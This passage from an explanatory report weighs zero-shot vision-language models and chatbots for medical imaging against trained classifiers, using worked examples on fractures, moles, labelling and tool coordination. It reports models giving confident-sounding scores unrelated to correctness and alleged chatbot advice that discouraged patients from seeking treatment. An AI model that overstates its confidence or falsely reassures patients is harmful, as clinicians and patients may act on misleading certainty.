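1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 138

patients who have the disease. If it sees five a year, collecting them takes more than 27 years. Zero-shot use removes the need for training images but not for test images, so the model is hardest to check on the diseases for which it has the least competition.

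### One model for everything, or for clinics that have nothing

One argument for zero-shot models is that a department that wants to detect forty findings would rather maintain one model than forty. CheXzero's developers made this case for chest X-rays, and the same argument applies to general-purpose models for every kind of image. But general medical ability doesn't establish accuracy on a particular task. Florea and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 95 per cent on practice questions for the American medical licensing examinations, on which GPT-4o scored 92 per cent. They take GPT-5's score as a sign that it is ready for high-stakes clinical reasoning, but it identified malignancy correctly in only 53 to 58 per cent of their mammogram questions.

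Florea and colleagues themselves conclude that general-purpose models can't yet replace purpose-built systems for tasks where the abnormality is hard to see. A hospital would therefore have to test the model separately on all forty findings. It would save the cost of training and maintaining forty networks, which could be considerable, but it would still have to do much of the labelling.

Khalafi and colleagues argued that BiomedCLIP could improve access to diagnosis in clinics that have no specialist and no classifier. In these clinics, a model only has to improve on what the staff can do unaided, and it can be inexpensive. The one in the Johannesburg study cost about two US cents per patient.

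This argument is sound but applies less often than it seems to. Anyone can download trained networks for chest X-rays, so a clinic without one may lack technical staff, approval or money for a commercial product. A zero-shot model needs some of the same things. Its low cost also doesn't help if its answers carry no information, as happened with two of the three chatbots on children's wrists.

### Rapid progress

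If a 2024 zero-shot model did worse than trained classifiers, newer models may have closed the gap by the time a hospital reads the results. The best evidence for this on chest X-rays is *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which tested many systems on six public sets. GPT-4o had a mean F1 of 0.42, about the same as three trained DenseNets (0.41 to 0.45). The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.53, ahead of all three.

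The DenseNets weren't a strong baseline. One of them was right only 44 per cent of the time on X-rays from the collection it had been trained on, which suggests a badly placed cutoff more than an inability to read the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a 2026 model, had a lower F1 than GPT-4o, so newer models don't necessarily perform better. A hospital also can't tell from an average improvement across models whether its chosen model has improved on the disease it cares about.

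Forecasts about this field also have a poor record. According to The Decoder, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called in 2016 for an end to the training of radiologists because software would soon do their work, and later had to back away from that position. He had treated the job as only image analysis. The progress argument is stronger for the narrower question of choosing between two kinds of software. It gives a hospital good reason to keep a set of labelled test images and try each new model on it, but not to buy a model that fails the test today.

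### What an alarm is worth

The wrist study shows why it matters that a model's errors are hard to adjust. Haupt and colleagues tested equal numbers of children with and without fractures, a balance that an emergency department would rarely see. Suppose instead that 1,000 children arrive, 200 of them with a fracture, and that each system keeps the sensitivity and specificity it had in the study. The results would be as follows.

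| Outcome | Trained network | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a fracture flagged (of 200) | 150 | 171 |
| Healthy children flagged (of 800) | 85 | 685 |
| Share of flagged children who have a fracture | 64% | 20% |
| Share of cleared children who have a fracture | 7% | 20% |

Twenty per cent of the children have a fracture, and the proportion is the same among those GPT-4o flags and those it clears, so its result gives the doctor no information about whether a child has one. GPT-4o does find 21 more fractures than the network, and a hospital that looked only at sensitivity would prefer it.

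The reason lies in the ratio of sensitivity to the false-alarm rate:

odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Before the test, the odds of a fracture are 200 to 800, or 0.25. A positive result multiplies these odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For the network, this ratio is 0.748 / 0.106, or about 7, which raises the odds to 1.76 and the probability of a fracture to 64 per cent. For GPT-4o, it is 0.854 / 0.856, or almost exactly 1, so a positive result barely changes the odds at any fracture rate.

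The 20 per cent rate is an assumption, and a different mix of injuries would change the figures for both systems. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024, and a newer model might do much better. The example doesn't show how well current chatbots perform, but it is a reason to ask for both sensitivity and specificity before trusting a positive result from any model.

A chatbot's yes-or-no answer also gives the hospital no threshold to adjust. Defenders of zero-shot models can reply that the problem is how people use them, since a user can ask for a probability instead, and GPT-5.5's probabilities for skin cancer were informative enough to set a cutoff. This approach works only if the probabilities are informative, and someone still has to label images to choose the cutoff.

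### Confidence that misleads and models that change

In the wrist study, the models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their answers were correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence averaged 79 out of 100 both when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-4o mostly repeated its answer as a number, high for "yes" and low for "no". Such figures do more harm than no figure if a busy doctor takes a 90 to mean that nine in ten such answers are correct.

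Some recent models, such as Claude Fable 5, seem to give more useful confidence ratings, but The Decoder reports that Grok 4.5 gives false answers considerably more often than its predecessor. The newer version answers more questions correctly, but it also expresses more confidence when it is wrong. A hospital that tested the earlier version and then accepted the update would be relying on test results from a different model.

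A hospital may not notice when the provider changes the model. Haupt and colleagues requested each model by its family name, such as "gpt-4o", which left the provider to choose the dated version. They recorded the versions, but a hospital that requests models the same way could get a new version overnight. Requesting a specific version prevents this until the provider withdraws it, as Google did with a Gemini version that Miki and colleagues had used.

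A trained classifier or an open VLM stored on the hospital's own computers doesn't change unless somebody changes it, but either can lose accuracy when the hospital buys a new scanner. The sensible precaution for any system is to keep a fixed set of labelled local images and retest the system on them after each change to the model, the prompt or the equipment. This takes little work once the images are labelled, but a hospital using a rented model can't treat validation as a one-time task.

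### Zero-shot models as second readers

A chatbot can serve as a second reader that checks for missed disease, but its usefulness depends on what it adds to the first reading. Many people who wouldn't let a chatbot diagnose alone would accept it in this role, which seems safe because a doctor or trained classifier has already read the image.

In the example above, the trained network clears 765 children, of whom 50 have a fracture. If GPT-4o then checked those 765 and its errors were unrelated to the network's, it would catch about 43 of the 50 missed fractures but also flag about 612 healthy children. About 7 per cent of the children it flagged would have a fracture, the same share as if the hospital had recalled children at random.

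A skilled model could do better, especially if it tends to be right where the first reader is wrong. The trials that show a benefit from a software reader, such as the Swedish one in breast screening, used trained classifiers, so their results don't transfer to chatbots. Any such tool may also erode doctors' own skills. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent. An observational study can't prove that the software caused the decline, but if it did, a clinic that lost access to its model would be worse off than before it adopted one.

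### Zero-shot models as labellers

A hospital could use a zero-shot model to label a large set of old scans, train an ordinary classifier on them, and use that classifier to read new scans. The classifier would have an adjustable threshold and would stay the same from one day to the next.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, measured when this works. They trained networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using small numbers of tissue images labelled by experts, with or without 50,000 more labelled by BiomedCLIP. The scores are AUROCs.

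| Expert-labelled images | Expert labels only | With 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

With ten expert labels, using BiomedCLIP improved the network from nearly useless to fair. With about 100 or more, it made the network worse. The change from benefit to harm came at 20 to 50 expert labels for skin lesions and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

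Xu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistakes BiomedCLIP makes. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of images, but a VLM makes the same mistake on every image of a certain type, and the network learns it. When the team replaced BiomedCLIP's tissue labels with randomly corrupted ones that had the same error rate of 27 per cent, the networks scored about 0.95 instead of 0.85. The pattern of the errors can therefore matter as much as their number, which makes it less reassuring that *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images* found no significant loss on lung cancer slides until about 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

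The crossover follows from a simple model. Suppose that a network trained on n expert labels has an avoidable error of α / n^β, which shrinks as n grows, and that the VLM's systematic mistakes add a fixed error δ. The two are equal at

n* = (α / δ)^(1/β)

The VLM's labels help below n* and hurt above it. A more accurate VLM has a smaller δ, which raises n*. Much better models than BiomedCLIP are now available, and n* may be much higher for a newer one.

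Xu and colleagues derive a rule for when a hospital should add a VLM's labels to its training data. The hospital first trains a network on its expert labels alone, and adds the VLM's labels only if the VLM scores higher than that network on a validation set. This test needs only 10 to 50 labelled images. The rule correctly predicted whether adding the VLM's labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 comparisons.

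Results were again poor for rare diseases. After training mostly on BiomedCLIP's labels, the networks had an AUROC of 0.46, worse than guessing, for hernia, which appears on 0.2 per cent of the chest X-rays. But the team had asked BiomedCLIP only whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal and used that answer as the label for every disease, so asking about hernia itself might have worked better.

General-purpose models look more dependable for labelling images in the work that comes before diagnosis. In *Vision-Language Models as Zero-Annotation Oracles in Histopathology*, Jain, Buzzanca and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL 8B to separate tissue from empty background on slides of transplanted kidneys, then trained a small network on its labels. The network slightly outperformed Qwen, with an F1 of 0.884 against 0.877, and ran about 100 times as fast. Jain and colleagues point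 out that telling tissue from background is much like recognising things in ordinary photographs. Their result therefore doesn't suggest that Qwen could label diseases as well.

### Language models that call trained classifiers

A language model can also act as a coordinator that receives the doctor's question, passes the image to several specialised models and combines their answers. This differs from zero-shot diagnosis because the specialised models still read the image.

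Gan and colleagues gave a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six such tools for chest X-rays, including CheXzero and the three DenseNets. They trained it on labelled X-rays to select which tool to rely on in each case. The table shows averages over their six test sets.

| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained coordinator with six tools | 0.822 | 0.578 |
| Majority vote of the six tools | 0.776 | 0.528 |
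| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0.750 | 0.530 |
| CheXzero alone | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Best DenseNet alone | 0.701 | 0.445 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone | 0.729 | 0.257 |

The language-model coordinator outperformed every tool it called. However, a simple majority vote that counted ties as "no disease" achieved nearly 40 per cent of the coordinator's accuracy gain over CheXzero without a language model. Three tools also performed nearly as well as six, so using fewer could reduce costs.

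An untrained model that coordinates other models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) had a Qwen model answer 618 chest X-ray questions using responses from two medical chatbots. The better chatbot scored 70.2 per cent alone, and the untrained coordinator scored 69.3 per cent. When the chatbots disagreed and at least one was right, the coordinator chose a right answer 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. In one case it chose the wrong answer, probably because that answer came with a longer explanation. Training raised the coordinator's overall score to 73.8 per cent, but it still chose correctly in only 64 per cent of these disagreements.

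A more elaborate coordinator produced similar results on chest CT. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model ten tools and a checklist to revise a draft report from CT-Chat, a VLM for CT scans. Even without training, the model improved the F1 averaged over 18 diseases. On scans from another hospital, however, it scored lower than CT-Chat on an F1 that gives common diseases more weight, and it scored higher only after training. When the prompt contained a false hint, the trained version kept 84 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 59 per cent for CT-Chat. The trained version's mean F1 was still only about 0.22, up from 0.16.

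Giving a coordinator fewer decisions can limit its mistakes. In *X-Ragent* (2026), a chest X-ray system, the language model chooses when to enlarge part of the image or look up a disease, but a separate program takes the measurements and checks that they are valid. When GPT-5.5 tried combining two trained skin classifiers, it helped for skin cancer in general but not for melanoma, which suggests that stronger models may need less training to act as coordinators. In all these designs, the hospital still needs good specialised models for the coordinator to call.

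### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

Many patients already use AI for health advice, whatever hospitals decide. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. OpenAI has since added a space to ChatGPT for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The Decoder reports that a growing number of people upload X-rays and MRI scans and trust the response.

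Many of these patients already have a radiologist's report, or soon will. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients now open nearly half of all radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan has seen them. A patient who reads a report alone may reasonably ask a chatbot to explain the jargon, and the models are much better at working with text than at reading images. In a survey that Tanatarova cites, 78 per cent of Americans were open to AI translating medical information for patients. If the patient uploads the scan as well, the chatbot may contradict the radiologist on weaker evidence.

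Other patients have an image but nobody to read it, such as a person with a changing mole and no dermatologist within reach. Their alternative to a chatbot may be no reading at all, so the chatbot should be judged on whether its answer leads to a better decision, not on how it compares with a trained classifier. Suppose that 1 per cent of the moles people ask about are melanomas, and that a chatbot matches GPT-5.5's sensitivity of 0.72 and specificity of 0.61 on the Derm7pt images. Of 1,000 moles, it would flag about 7 of the 10 melanomas and 386 harmless moles. A "yes" would raise the chance of melanoma from 1 to about 2 per cent, and a "no" would lower it to about 0.5 per cent. Neither answer should have much effect on whether the person seeks an examination. Phone pictures would probably give worse results than Derm7pt's images, which include views through a skin scope.

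When patients use a chatbot at home, a false alarm causes worry and perhaps leads to an appointment, but false reassurance can keep a sick person away from a doctor. A Florida man has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in the lung nearly killed him, and the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy has filed a wrongful-death suit. Tanatarova reports both cases, which are unproven and concern medical advice rather than the reading of scans. If a patient has no other reading of a scan, a chatbot that finds signs of disease can give them a useful reason to seek care, but one that finds none doesn't justify ignoring symptoms.
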